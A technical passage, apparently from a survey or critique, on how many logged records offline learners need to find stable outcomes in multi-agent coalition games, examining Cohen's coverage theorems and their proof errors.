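The surrogate gap is 0.2, although the true gap is zero. In every row, the best optimistic value comes from keeping the current strategy, which counts as a deviation. The surrogate gap is therefore always at least twice an agent's bonus at its current strategy.

Now suppose Ben and Cleo rarely met in finance, so the error bar on their value there is 0.6. They don't share finance in this outcome, but Ben could add it. His optimistic value would then be 0.85 from logistics, −0.45 from Ana in finance and 0.8 from Cleo in finance, or 1.2 in total. The surrogate gap rises to 0.45, the difference between this total and his current pessimistic value. Part of that gap is slack, because the surrogate counts the error in the value of logistics twice. Ben would keep logistics either way, so that error can't affect his choice.

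### Cohen's Theorem 1

The surrogate gap would be of little use if every strategy had a large one. Cohen's Theorem 1 limits how large the smallest can be. Let φ* be any stable strategy, and let $\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ be the optimisation error, the amount by which the output's surrogate gap may exceed the smallest possible. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\varphi^{\mathrm{out}})\le 2\max_i\Big[\max_{\varphi_i'}\mathbb{E}_{(\varphi_i',\varphi^*_{-i})}[b_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\varphi^*}[b_i]\Big]+\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

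To prove this, note that an estimate exceeds the true mean by at most one bonus, so the optimistic value exceeds it by at most two. In the same way, the pessimistic value falls short by at most two. At φ*, therefore, any agent i and any deviation satisfy

$$\overline V_i(\varphi_i',\varphi^*_{-i})-\underline V_i(\varphi^*)\le \big[V_i(\varphi_i',\varphi^*_{-i})-V_i(\varphi^*)\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}_{(\varphi_i',\varphi^*_{-i})}[b_i]+2\,\mathbb{E}_{\varphi^*}[b_i].$$

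The first bracket is at most zero because φ* is stable, so the rest of the expression bounds the surrogate gap at φ*. The output's surrogate gap is at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ larger than the one at φ*, and its true gap is no larger than its surrogate gap, which proves the theorem.

The argument in Cohen's appendix is longer and has a stray factor of 2 in its last line. Like the faulty proof of Theorem 2, it replaces the maximum of a sum with the sum of the maxima. This can only increase the result, so the step is valid in an upper bound.

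The bonuses in the theorem are evaluated at φ* and its unilateral deviations, not at the output, so the log needs to cover the neighbourhood of only one stable outcome. The learner doesn't have to know which outcome that is, since φ* appears only in the proof. φ* doesn't have to be exactly stable either. If its gap is 0.02, the first bracket is at most 0.02 and the bound grows by that much.

A learner that ignored the bonuses would need a better log. If it outputs a strategy that is exactly stable for the estimated utilities, the true gap is at most the expected bonus at that strategy plus the expected bonus at its worst deviation. This bound has no factor of 2, but it depends on the bonuses around the output, and the learner may have picked an outcome whose deviations never appear in the log. To rule this out, the log would have to cover every outcome the learner might pick.

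The method places weaker requirements on the log but takes more computing time. Cui and Du acknowledge that, in the worst case, the learner must search through all the strategies it is considering. Cohen instead moves each agent's strategy step by step towards its optimistic best reply. This procedure can stall before it reaches the minimum, so $\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is unknown in practice and Theorem 1 alone guarantees little about the result. The surrogate gap of the strategy it returns is still a valid bound on that strategy's true gap.

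### How many records a general game needs

To turn Theorem 1 into a number of records, one has to bound the expected bonuses. In a game without special structure, the learner estimates each joint action separately, and what matters is how often the log contains the joint actions near φ*. Cui and Du measure this with the unilateral coverage coefficient. For a game played once, with logging policy ρ, it is

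$$C(\varphi)=\max_{i,\ \varphi_i',\ \mathbf{a}}\ \frac{(\varphi_i',\varphi_{-i})(\mathbf{a})}{\rho(\mathbf{a})},$$

where the numerator is the probability of **a** after agent i deviates. If C = 50, no deviation makes any joint action more than 50 times as likely as it is in the log. Let C* be the smallest value of C at any equilibrium. It is finite exactly when unilateral coverage holds.

Cui and Du prove their bounds for Markov games, in which players move for H steps through S possible states. With M records, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap is at most:

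| Game and type of bonus | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum, point-wise bonus | $\sqrt{C^*SAB\,H^5/M}$ |
| The same, with error bars that use the observed variance | $\sqrt{C^*SAB\,H^3/M}$ |
| Two players, zero-sum, strategy-wise bonus | $\sqrt{C^*S(A+B)H^4/M}$ |
| n players, any payoffs, strategy-wise bonus | $n\sqrt{C^*S^2\big(\sum_j A_j\big)H^4/M}$ |

A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players, and $A_j$ is the number available to player j. The last row has a factor of n because Cui and Du add up the gains of all the players. This factor is in their theorem but missing from the corollary that summarises the theorem. It disappears if we count only the largest gain by any one player, as Cohen does.

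The product AB in the point-wise bounds comes from placing an error bar on every joint action and then averaging the error bars. If p(**a**) is the probability of a joint action after some deviation, its error bar is about $1/\sqrt{M\rho(\mathbf{a})}$. Since p is at most C*ρ, the average is at most

$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}}\frac{p(\mathbf{a})}{\sqrt{M\rho(\mathbf{a})}}\le\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{M}}\sum_{\mathbf{a}}\sqrt{p(\mathbf{a})}\le\sqrt{\frac{C^*N}{M}},$$

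where N is the number of joint actions that p can produce. With widely mixed strategies, N can be as large as AB.

This is wasteful, because errors in separate estimates partly cancel when the learner averages them. If 100 joint actions each appear 100 times in a log of 10,000 records, each estimate is off by roughly 0.1, but their average is off by only about 0.01. The strategy-wise bonus puts one error bar on the average itself:

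$$\sqrt{\sum_{\mathbf{a}}\frac{p(\mathbf{a})^2}{M\rho(\mathbf{a})}}\le\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{M}}.$$

N no longer appears, but the error bar must now hold for every mixed strategy at once. This widens it by a factor of about $\sqrt{\sum_j A_j}$, so a sum of the numbers of actions replaces the product. The new bonus is also convex in each player's strategy, so a player's optimistic best reply is still a single action and the learner need not search over mixtures.

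### Why counting actions is too expensive for coalitions

An agent that may join any non-empty set of k slots has $2^k-1$ actions, so even the sum of the agents' action counts grows exponentially with the number of slots. With ten agents and five slots, this sum is 310. If the stable outcome is pure, the coverage coefficient is at least 301, because the logging policy must split its probability among that outcome and the 300 joint actions that differ from it in one agent's action. For a gap of 0.1, with utilities between 0 and 1, the bound gives about 310 × 301 / 0.01, or 9 million records. With ten slots, it gives about 10 billion.

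Cui and Du's method can remove one of the two factors. If the learner considers only a limited class of strategies, the logarithm of the number of strategies in that class replaces the sum over actions. A symmetric slot game always has a pure stable outcome, so the learner can consider only pure strategies, which reduces 310 to about 34.

The coverage coefficient is harder to remove. It is at least $2^k-1$ at any equilibrium, pure or mixed, and it can be far larger. If the logging policy picks joint actions uniformly at random, the coefficient at a pure stable outcome is 820 trillion, the number of joint actions. In such a log, though, any two agents share any given slot in more than a quarter of the records, so their pair value there is easy to estimate. The coefficient is huge only because every joint action counts as a separate unknown.

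### Coverage depends on how the players behave

Hidden information can change which outcome is stable, and therefore which neighbourhood the log must cover. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* gives an example. Each of two players has a private type drawn uniformly from K ≥ 3 possibilities. Each player either passes, which scores 1, or guesses the other's type, which scores 2 if right and 0 if wrong. A player's payoff is half the difference between the two scores.

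If types are hidden, a guess scores 2/K on average, which is less than 1, so both players pass. If both types are visible, both players name the right type. Suppose that in the log each player passes half the time and makes each of the K guesses with probability 1/(2K). The coverage coefficient is the inverse probability of one player's equilibrium action times the inverse probability of the other player's least common action. This gives 2 × 2K = 4K with hidden types and 2K × 2K = 4K² with visible types. For ten types the coefficients are 40 and 400, so the same guarantee requires ten times as many records when both types are visible.

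The comparison reverses if passing is rare in the log. When each player passes with probability 1/(K² + 1) and makes each guess equally often, the coefficient for ten types is 10,201 with hidden types and about 1,020 with visible ones. Visible types also let each player deviate in more ways, since it can react to the other's type, but this does not affect the coefficient. At any fixed strategy the two coefficients are equal, because a deviating player can already put all its probability on the action the log covers worst.

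For games with hidden types, the paper proves that a pessimistic learner's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, the same rate as in Cui and Du's bounds. The proof assumes that the log records both players' types, as an auction platform's log might, even though each player sees only its own type when it acts.

### Why a single decision-maker needs less

A learner that advises one decision-maker does not need records of the alternatives. *Offline Learning for Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that must pick a set of items, such as products to show a customer. Each logged record contains a set that someone tried and the outcomes of the items the customer looked at. This resembles per-pair feedback because the learner sees these outcomes separately.

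Their algorithm lowers the estimate of each item's value by an error bar, $\sqrt{\log(4mM/\delta)/(2N_i)}$, where m is the number of items and $N_i$ is the number of times item i's outcome appears in the log. It then gives the lowered values to an ordinary optimisation routine, which treats them as the true values and picks the best set.

Liu and colleagues' two coverage conditions concern only the optimal set. Let $p_i$ be the probability of seeing item i's outcome when someone uses the optimal set, and $q_i$ the probability of seeing it in a record of the log. The first condition bounds the largest ratio $p_i/q_i$ by a constant $C_\infty$, and the second bounds the sum of the ratios by a constant $C_1$. If the reward is a plain sum, the optimal set has r items, and their outcomes are always visible, then the loss is at most $r\sqrt{C_\infty/M}$ under the first condition and $\sqrt{rC_1/M}$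 under the second, up to constants and logarithms.

The sum $C_1$ is the better measure when only a few items are rare. If four of five optimal items appear in every record and the fifth in one of every hundred, then $C_\infty$ is 100 and $C_1$ is 104. The bound based on $C_\infty$ is about $50/\sqrt{M}$, while the one based on $C_1$ is about $23/\sqrt{M}$. Liu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat a loss of order $r\sqrt{C_\infty/M}$ on every problem with a given $C_\infty$, so their guarantee is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm outperformed the baselines in experiments on ranking products and on caching language models' answers, with synthetic and real data.

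The log does not have to contain the optimal set as a whole, as long as it contains the parts. In the caching problem, a company wants to store the answers to queries that are frequent and expensive to process. A log recorded with an empty cache is ideal because the company processes every query and observes its cost, even though nobody would choose an empty cache.

Pessimism works here for a simple reason. Let r(S) be the true reward of a set and $\underline r(S)$ its pessimistic estimate, and let Ŝ be the set with the highest pessimistic estimate and S* the optimal set. Then

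$$r(S^*)-r(\hat S)\le r(S^*)-\underline r(\hat S)\le r(S^*)-\underline r(S^*).$$

The right-hand side is the error at S* and involves no other set.

In a game, the learner also has to estimate each agent's best attainable utility. With a single agent, this is the same whatever the learner recommends, so it can be ignored and the learner can simply maximise the current utility. With several agents, what Ben could get by deviating depends on where Ana and Cleo are, which the learner also chooses. The learner must therefore compare outcomes by how much agents could gain by deviating from them. If it were pessimistic about deviations with no records, it would call an outcome stable just because nobody had ever tried to leave it. It therefore has to be optimistic about deviations, and only records of those deviations can lower its optimistic estimates.

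### An exception when values are symmetric

In symmetric slot games, a learner can sometimes do without records of deviations, by an argument that is not in Cohen's paper. Because a deviating agent's gain raises the potential Φ (half the total utility) by the same amount, no agent can gain more than the distance between Φ and its maximum:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\varphi)\le\Phi_{\max}-\Phi(\varphi).$$

The learner can treat the potential Φ as the reward of a single decision-maker and pick the joint action with the highest pessimistic potential. By the same chain of inequalities, the gap of the chosen action is at most the sum of all the agents' bonuses at **a***, the joint action that maximises Φ. With per-pair feedback, it is enough for the log to contain every pair that shares a slot in **a***, together in that same slot.

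This doesn't contradict the impossibility proofs, because a log can contain **a*** in one game and miss it in another that looks the same. In the earlier example, one agent is always in slot 1 and the other, in the log, is always in slot 2. The pessimistic learner keeps them apart, which is right if their value for each other in slot 1 is −1, because the log then contains the best outcome. If the value is +1, the log misses the best outcome and the learner's gap is 1.

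The log is consistent with both cases, so it can't be used to check whether the learner's guarantee applies. The surrogate gap is at least 1 in both cases, which correctly indicates that the outcome may be unstable. Maximising the potential is also computationally hard. With two slots, one slot per agent and only negative values, it is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard even when every value is known.

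## Per-pair feedback: how much data is enough

When the log has a separate score for every partner in every slot, the learner can estimate each pair's value by averaging. These averages are accurate only if each relevant pair has met often enough. Cohen states the required number of records in terms of team sizes, but the proof does not account for rare pairs. Counting pairs instead gives a correct and much smaller bound.

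### Averages and error bars

$N_{ij}^{\ell}$ is the number of records in which agents i and j are both in slot ℓ. The learner estimates their pair value in that slot as the average of the pair's utilities in those records, or 0 if they never met there. To estimate what agent i gets from a joint action, the learner adds up the estimates for all the partners i would meet. One record can update many averages. If ten agents share a slot, the record contains a new draw for each of their 45 pairs.

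Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can be from the true mean. If N independent draws lie between −1 and 1, the chance that their average is off by more than $\sqrt{2\log(2/\eta)/N}$ is at most η, whatever the distribution. Cohen gives each pair an error bar of this form and adds them up to get the agent's bonus:

$$b_i(\mathbf{a})=\sum_{\ell\in a_i}\ \sum_{j\neq i,\ \ell\in a_j}\sqrt{\frac{2\log\big(4(n+1)k/\delta\big)}{\max(N_{ij}^{\ell},1)}}$$

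With three consultants, two slots and δ = 0.05, a pair's error bar is 0.18 after 400 meetings and 0.018 after 40,000. A pair that never met has an error bar of 3.6, which is wide enough to include every value between −1 and 1.

All the error bars must hold at once, so η has to be δ divided by the number of pair values, kn(n−1)/2. This gives log(kn(n−1)/δ). Cohen's logarithm instead contains (n+1)k, the number of combinations of slot and team size. Jiang and colleagues use the same expression for congestion games, where it is correct because their learner keeps one average for each combination of facility and number of users. For pairs, Cohen's logarithm is too small once there are six or more agents, but the effect is minor. With 25 agents, five slots and δ = 0.01, the error bars should be about 8% wider than Cohen's.

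### Cohen's Theorem 3

Cohen measures the quality of a log by the size coefficient. For a stable strategy φ*, it is the largest ratio between the probability of a team size after a deviation and its probability in the log:

$$C_{\mathrm{size}}=\max_{i,\ \varphi_i',\ \ell,\ \alpha}\ \frac{d_\ell^{(\varphi^*_{-i},\,\varphi_i')}(\alpha)}{d_\ell^{\rho}(\alpha)}$$

The maximum is over sizes α that the logging policy can produce.

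According to Theorem 3, if size coverage holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\varphi^{\mathrm{out}})\le\frac{8kn(n+1)\,C_{\mathrm{size}}\,\log\!\big(\tfrac{4(n+1)k}{\delta}\big)\sqrt{2(n-1)}\,\Big[\tfrac{n-1}{2}+\sqrt{\tfrac n2}\Big]}{\sqrt M}+\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

Corollary 1 sets the right-hand side to ε and solves for M. For large n, the required number of records is about

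$$\frac{32\,k^2n^7\,C_{\mathrm{size}}^2\,\log^2\!\big(4(n+1)k/\delta\big)}{(\varepsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}})^2}.$$

Doubling the number of slots roughly quadruples the number of records needed, and doubling the number of agents multiplies it by about 128. The corollary assumes that the optimisation error $\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is much smaller than ε. If this error were half of ε, the learner would need four times as many records as with perfect optimisation.

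For learners that output a pure outcome, Cohen replaces the factor n + 1 in the bound on the gap with 3. The proof sums one term for each size a slot could have, giving n + 1 terms under mixed strategies but only three around a pure outcome. The number of records needed then grows like k²n⁵ instead of k²n⁷. The printed formula for this case starts with 576, but squaring the bound gives 1,152.

Cohen also proves that a suitable logging policy brings the size coefficient down to 3 or less, but the policy used in the proof doesn't always achieve this. That policy picks uniformly among the joint actions at most one move away from a pure stable outcome. Suppose ten agents each choose one of two slots, and at the stable outcome one agent is alone in slot 1. The policy then picks among 11 joint actions, only one of which leaves slot 1 empty, so the coefficient is 11. A policy that puts zero, one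 or two agents in slot 1, each with probability 1/3, does achieve 3.

With a less carefully designed log, the coefficient can be huge even though the log is good. Suppose the ten agents choose by coin toss and the stable outcome has everyone in slot 1. All ten are together in slot 1 in about one record out of 1,024, so the coefficient is 1,024, and its square multiplies the number of records by about a million. Yet any two agents are together in slot 1 in about a quarter of the records, which is enough to estimate the averages.

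### How rare pairs drop out of the proof

The opposite case is worse, because a log can have a small size coefficient and still contain almost no information about an important pair. This is hard to see in the proof of Theorem 3, where it is spread over several steps.

The problem starts in Lemma 6, which is meant to show that the error bars are valid but covers only pairs that met at least once. If two agents are worth 1 to each other but never met, their estimate is 0 and the error is 1, but the lemma's bound includes nothing for them. The definition of the bonus does give such a pair an error bar above 1, but the later sums leave these pairs out as well. If an unlogged pair matters at φ* or after a deviation from it, the true expected bonus stays large however long the log is.

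The proof is correct at first for the pairs that did meet. If i and j share slot ℓ in a fraction $d_\ell^{\rho}(i,j)$ of the records on average, their error bar is at most about $1/\sqrt{M\,d_\ell^{\rho}(i,j)}$, ignoring logarithms. Cohen then multiplies this bound by the sum of the probabilities of all possible team sizes, which is 1. The proof could have stopped there, with a bound that depends only on how often pairs meet. Instead, Cohen bounds each size's probability by the size coefficient times that size's probability in the log, and then bounds the probability in the log by the sum of all the pair probabilities in the slot. The second inequality fails for sizes 0 and 1 because slots with fewer than two members contain no pairs.

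The proof now has terms of the form $d_\ell^{\rho}(i',j')/\sqrt{d_\ell^{\rho}(i,j)}$, where i′ and j′ are any other pair. When i′ and j′ meet more often than i and j, the proof replaces the probability under the root with the larger one. This step is invalid in an upper bound because it makes the term smaller. If i and j meet once in 10,000 records and i′ and j′ meet in half of them, the term is 0.5/0.01 = 50, but the replacement reduces it to 0.71, which no longer depends on how rarely i and j meet.

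Finally, the proof bounds the sum of the pair probabilities in a slot by 1. But this sum is the expected number of pairs in the slot, which can be as high as n(n−1)/2, or 45 if all ten agents are always present. Correcting this step alone would change n⁷ to n⁸.

These errors make the theorem false even when every relevant pair appears in the log with positive probability. In the earlier four-agent example, agents 1 and 2 never meet, so the learner cannot tell whether they are worth 1 or −1 to each other. If the logging policy instead puts agent 1 in slot 1 once in a trillion records, pair coverage holds and the size coefficient is about 4. With δ = 0.05 and perfect optimisation, Theorem 3 then bounds the gap by 0.25 after about 60 billion records. But there is a 94% chance that the two agents never meet in a log of that length. A log with no meeting is equally likely in the game where they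 are worth 1 to each other and the game where they are worth −1, so in one of these games the learner's gap is at least 0.5 at least 47% of the time.

### A bound that counts pairs

The following bound relies only on Theorem 1. A pair of agents is relevant if they share a slot at φ*, or would share one after one of them moved to the other's slot. Suppose that in each record, every relevant pair appears together in its slot with probability at least p, and that no agent joins more than s slots. Let L = log(kn(n−1)/δ), which comes from a union bound over all pair values.

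A relevant pair meets at least Mp times on average. By a standard bound on random counts, the chance that it meets fewer than Mp/2 times is at most $e^{-Mp/8}$. If every relevant pair meets at least that often, each error bar is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L}{Mp/2}}=2\sqrt{\frac{L}{Mp}}.$$

An agent in s slots has at most s(n−1) meetings with partners, so its bonus is at most s(n−1) times this. Theorem 1 adds the bonus after the worst deviation to the bonus at φ* and doubles the result:

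$$\mathrm{Gap}(\varphi^{\mathrm{out}})\le 8s(n-1)\sqrt{\frac{L}{Mp}}+\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$$

With perfect optimisation, a gap of at most ε therefore requires no more than

$$M=\frac{64\,s^2(n-1)^2\log\big(kn(n-1)/\delta\big)}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

records. The probability of failure is at most δ plus $\tfrac12kn(n-1)e^{-Mp/8}$ for the chance that some pair meets too rarely.

If a log records five agents who each choose one of two slots by coin toss, any two agents share a given slot a quarter of the time, so p = 1/4. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is log 800 ≈ 6.7, and the formula gives about 110,000 records. The extra probability of failure is far below one in a trillion. For the same guarantee, Theorem 3 would require about 40 billion records, even with a size coefficient of 3, and the corrected pure-strategy version would require about 10 billion.

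Changing one part of the example at a time shows what drives the number:

| Change | p | Records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 110,000 |
| ε = 0.25 | 1/4 | 440,000 |
| Ten agents | 1/4 | 680,000 |
| Four slots | 1/16 | 480,000 |
| A relevant pair meets in only 1% of records | 1/100 | 2.7 million |

The number of slots affects how much data is needed mainly through p, since agents who spread out over more slots meet less often in each. Otherwise it appears only in the logarithm. Cohen's bound has a factor of k² because the proof adds up error bars over all k slots, including those the agent doesn't join.

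Asymmetric preferences, with two values per pair, raise the number in the example by only about 10%, to 121,000.

Even the smaller bound is higher than necessary, because it assumes that every agent meets everyone else both before and after moving. Suppose the stable outcome splits the five agents into teams of three and two. An agent in the larger team has two partners and would have two if it moved, while an agent in the smaller team has one and would have three. Each total is four instead of the eight assumed in the formula, so a quarter of the records, about 27,000, is enough.

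### When a pair's value depends on the size of the team

All of this assumes that each pair's value is fixed. If the value changes with team size, the average mixes different values, and more data shrinks the error bar around a number that may be wrong for every team size.

In Cohen's six-agent games from the proof of Theorem 2, every logged pair value is 1 in slot 1 and negative in slot 2. With a long enough log, the estimates make slot 1 better for each agent whatever the others do, so the method puts all six agents there. In the second game, that outcome has a true gap of 5, but its surrogate gap approaches zero as the log grows.

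To handle such games, the learner must keep a separate average for each pair, slot and team size, and the log must contain each relevant pair at each relevant size. In the five-agent example with a three–two split, the relevant sizes are two, three and four. Two given agents are alone together in a given slot in one record out of 32, so p falls from 1/4 to 1/32. The logarithm also grows slightly because there are more averages. Together, these changes raise the number of records required by the general formula from 110,000 to about 1.1 million.

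Cohen's existence proof also needs fixed pair values, and without them a pure stable outcome may not exist. Suppose three people choose between two rooms and have these values for each other in both:

| Pair | Only the two of them | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1 | −1 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0 | 0.5 |

If Ana and Ben are together, Cleo joins them and gets 1. Ana now has −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so she leaves for the empty room. Ben is left with Cleo and gets 0, so he follows Ana to get 1, which restores the original grouping. The only other grouping, Ana with Cleo and Ben alone, is also unstable because Ana would leave Cleo to join Ben. No pure outcome is stable even though the values are symmetric, so the pure-strategy version of the method cannot find one.

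If the value depends on the size of the team but is the same for all pairs, the game is a congestion game, and a pure stable outcome exists again. The right coverage condition therefore depends on what determines a pair's value:

| A pair's value in a slot depends on | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Who the two agents are | Each relevant pair |
| The size of the team | Each relevant size |
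| Both | Each relevant pair at each relevant size |

Cohen calls size coverage "sufficient and necessary", but the claims of sufficiency and necessity concern different games. The argument for necessity in Theorem 2 uses games from the second row, while the estimator in Theorem 3 is designed for games from the first. In the first row, pair coverage is the sufficient and necessary condition. It is sufficient by the bound above, and necessary in the sense that it can't be loosened by even one pair, as shown earlier.

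### Which part of the bound is optimal

Cohen describes the number of records in Corollary 1 as optimal up to logarithmic factors, but only in its dependence on ε. Halving the target gap quadruples the number of records, and no method could avoid this. The paper does not prove this but cites two other papers. One, by Hassani and colleagues, is about stochastic optimisation. The other, Bai and Jin's *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is about two players with opposed interests and a learner that improves by playing both sides.

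Bai and Jin show that in games with H steps, S states per step, and A and B actions for the two players, any learner needs at least on the order of H²S(A+B)/ε² rounds. They prove this by giving one player no real choice and applying a known result about a single decision-maker. Their main algorithm needs about H⁴S²AB/ε² rounds, so it too is optimal only in ε, and they leave open the best dependence on the other quantities. Their result does not involve the number of agents, the number of slots or the coverage of a log.

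Cohen argues in a remark that the scaling with n and k is "inevitable", because the log must contain on the order of nk different joint actions to cover all deviations. But size coverage can require far fewer. In the earlier example with ten agents and two slots, three joint actions are enough, one for each size of slot 1. Even if the log did need nk joint actions, this would not explain a factor of k²n⁷.

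A pair of games, which is not in Cohen's paper, gives a lower bound that depends on p and n. In both games, agents 2 to n are always in slot 1, and agent 1 chooses between joining them and being alone in slot 2. Agent 1 and each of the other agents are worth μ to each other in the first game and −μ in the second, with (n−1)μ just above 2ε. All other values are 0. If the learner's output puts agent 1 in slot 1 with probability q, the gap is (n−1)μ(1−q) in the first game and (n−1)μq in the second. These gaps add up to more than 2ε, so any output has a gap above ε in at least one game, and the learner has to find out which game it faces.

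Suppose each utility between agent 1 and a partner is either 1 or −1, with mean μ or −μ. Telling these means apart takes on the order of 1/μ² draws, which is about (n−1)²/(4ε²). Agent 1 is in slot 1 in a fraction p of the records, and each of those contains n − 1 draws. The learner therefore needs on the order of

$$\frac{n-1}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

records. This matches the pair-based bound in ε and p, up to constants and logarithms. That bound contains (n−1)² where the lower bound has n − 1, so the best dependence on n is still open. The constants are far apart too. For the example with five agents, two slots, p = 1/4, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this argument shows only that some games require at least 13 records, while the upper bound is 110,000.

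## Per-group feedback: recovering parts from totals

When the log holds only totals, the learner can't average a pair's scores, because it never sees them. But it can treat each total as a linear equation, in which the total equals the sum of the unknown pair values for everyone the agent met, plus noise. Different groupings give different equations, and with enough of them the learner can estimate the individual pair values.

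### When totals determine the pair values

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 share one slot and meet nobody anywhere else. Without noise, their totals are

$$t_1=d_{12}+d_{13},\qquad t_2=d_{12}+d_{23},\qquad t_3=d_{13}+d_{23}.$$

Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves twice the value of agents 1 and 2, so

$$d_{12}=\frac{t_1+t_2-t_3}{2},$$

and the other two pairs work the same way. If Ana, Ben and Cleo are all in finance, their totals are −0.1, −0.3 and 0.6. The formula gives (−0.1 − 0.3 − 0.6)/2 = −0.5 for Ana and Ben, which is their true value.

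Noise does not make this recovery harder, because in Cohen's model each meeting produces one random draw that both agents receive. The formula therefore returns the exact draw for each pair, and the learner can turn every record of a trio's totals into a per-pair record. This depends on symmetry, because if Ana's value for Ben could differ from Ben's value for Ana, there would be six unknowns and only three equations.

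A group of four gives four equations for six unknown pair values. If the values of pairs 1–2 and 3–4 rise by 0.3 and those of pairs 1–3 and 2–4 fall by 0.3, no agent's total changes, because each agent belongs to one raised pair and one lowered pair. The learner therefore can't detect the difference, however often the same four agents meet. Records of games without agent 4 solve the problem. The totals of the remaining trio determine their three pair values, and subtracting each one's trio total from their total in the full group gives their value with agent 4.

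In general, one joint action gives at most n equations, while there are kn(n−1)/2 pair values, so the log must contain at least k(n−1)/2 different joint actions to determine them all. That is 23 for ten agents and five slots, whereas with per-pair feedback a single joint action can be enough. Overlap makes the values harder to recover. If a trio always shares two slots, the formula gives only the sum of each pair's two values, the same ambiguity as in the earlier two-agent example.

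### Ridge regression, step by step

Real totals are noisy and logs mix groups of many sizes, so Cohen estimates the pair values by ridge regression, a standard way to solve many noisy linear equations at once. Jiang and colleagues had already treated the totals in congestion games as this kind of linear problem.

The learner first lists the unknowns. For agent i, the list $\theta_i$ contains its value for every partner in every slot. The indicator vector of a joint action has the same length, with a 1 wherever agent i shares that slot with that partner and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up gives the agent's mean utility. Cohen joins the lists of all agents into one vector θ with n²k entries and writes $z_i(\mathbf a)$ for agent i's indicator vector, with zeros in the places that belong to other agents. Then

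$$d_i(\mathbf a)=z_i(\mathbf a)^{\top}\theta.$$

Cohen's lists also contain each agent's value for itself. This value is always 0, so the learner should drop it. Otherwise the learner would treat the utility of being alone in a slot as one more unknown.

Next, the learner summarises which meetings took place in a matrix:

$$V=I+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i(\mathbf a^m)\,z_i(\mathbf a^m)^{\top}$$

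Each diagonal entry of V is one plus the number of records in which an agent met a particular partner in a particular slot. Each off-diagonal entry is the number of records in which two such meetings both occurred.

The estimate combines this matrix with the logged totals $v_i(\mathbf a^m)$:

$$\hat\theta=V^{-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i(\mathbf a^m)\,v_i(\mathbf a^m)$$

This choice minimises the sum of the squared errors plus the squared length of θ. The second term adds the identity matrix I to V. It pulls the estimates towards 0 and gives the equations a unique solution even when the log alone does not determine θ.

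Finally, each joint action gets a bonus:

$$b_i(\mathbf a)=\sqrt{\beta}\,\sqrt{z_i(\mathbf a)^{\top}V^{-1}z_i(\mathbf a)}$$

$$\sqrt\beta=2\sqrt{n^2k}+\sqrt{n^2k\,\log(1+M/n)+2\log\!\big(4(n+1)k/\delta\big)}$$

The multiplier √β is the same for all joint actions. The other factor depends on how much information the log contains about this combination of partners. If an agent met only one partner at a time, V would be diagonal, and the factor for a partner it met N times would be $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, which is almost the error bar of an ordinary average. When partners appear together, the factor depends on the combinations in which they appear.

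### A direction the log never varies

Suppose every one of M records has Ana, Ben and Cleo together in finance. Ana's indicator vector, with one entry for Ben and one for Cleo, is always (1, 1). Her part of V is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1+M & M\\ M & 1+M\end{pmatrix}.$$

If a joint action has Ana meet both colleagues, the second factor of the bonus is $\sqrt{2/(2M+1)}$, or 0.01 after 10,000 records. If she meets only Ben, the factor is $\sqrt{(M+1)/(2M+1)}$, which never falls below 0.7 because the log contains plenty of information about the sum of her two values but none about their difference.

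The regression splits each total evenly. From Ana's total of −0.1, it estimates −0.05 each for Ben and Cleo, although the true values are −0.5 and 0.4. From Cleo's total of 0.6, it estimates 0.3 for Ana, so the pair of Ana and Cleo gets two different estimates, −0.05 and 0.3.

Yet the trio formula recovers all three values from these very totals. The regression misses them because it estimates each agent's values separately and never uses the fact that Ana's value for Cleo equals Cleo's value for Ana. There is a benefit to this, since the same method works for asymmetric preferences. When preferences are symmetric, a learner can do better by giving each pair a single entry. For the trio, each record then adds

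$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\1&2&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

to V. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 4, 1 and 1, so the information grows in every direction. The factor for a single pair shrinks like $\sqrt{3/(4M)}$.

### Covariance coverage

Cohen's condition for per-group feedback rules out logs with too little variation. It requires a stable strategy φ* and a constant c > 0 such that, for every agent i and every strategy $\varphi_i'$ it could switch to,

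$$V\succeq I+Mc\;\mathbb E_{\mathbf a\sim(\varphi^*_{-i},\varphi_i')}\big[z_i(\mathbf a)z_i(\mathbf a)^{\top}\big].$$

The sign ⪰ means that $x^{\top}Ax\ge x^{\top}Bx$ for every vector x, where A and B are the matrices on the left and right. The condition requires the real log to be at least as informative, in every direction, as a log of cM records collected while the agents play any one deviation from φ*. If c = 0.1, then 10,000 real records must be at least as informative as 1,000 records of any one deviation.

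The condition doesn't always require that the pair values be recoverable separately from the log. Suppose each agent joins one slot and the stable outcome puts everyone in the same slot. Each agent can then only stay with the whole group or leave and be alone. A log in which the whole group is always together in that slot is enough, because no agent's decision depends on the separate values.

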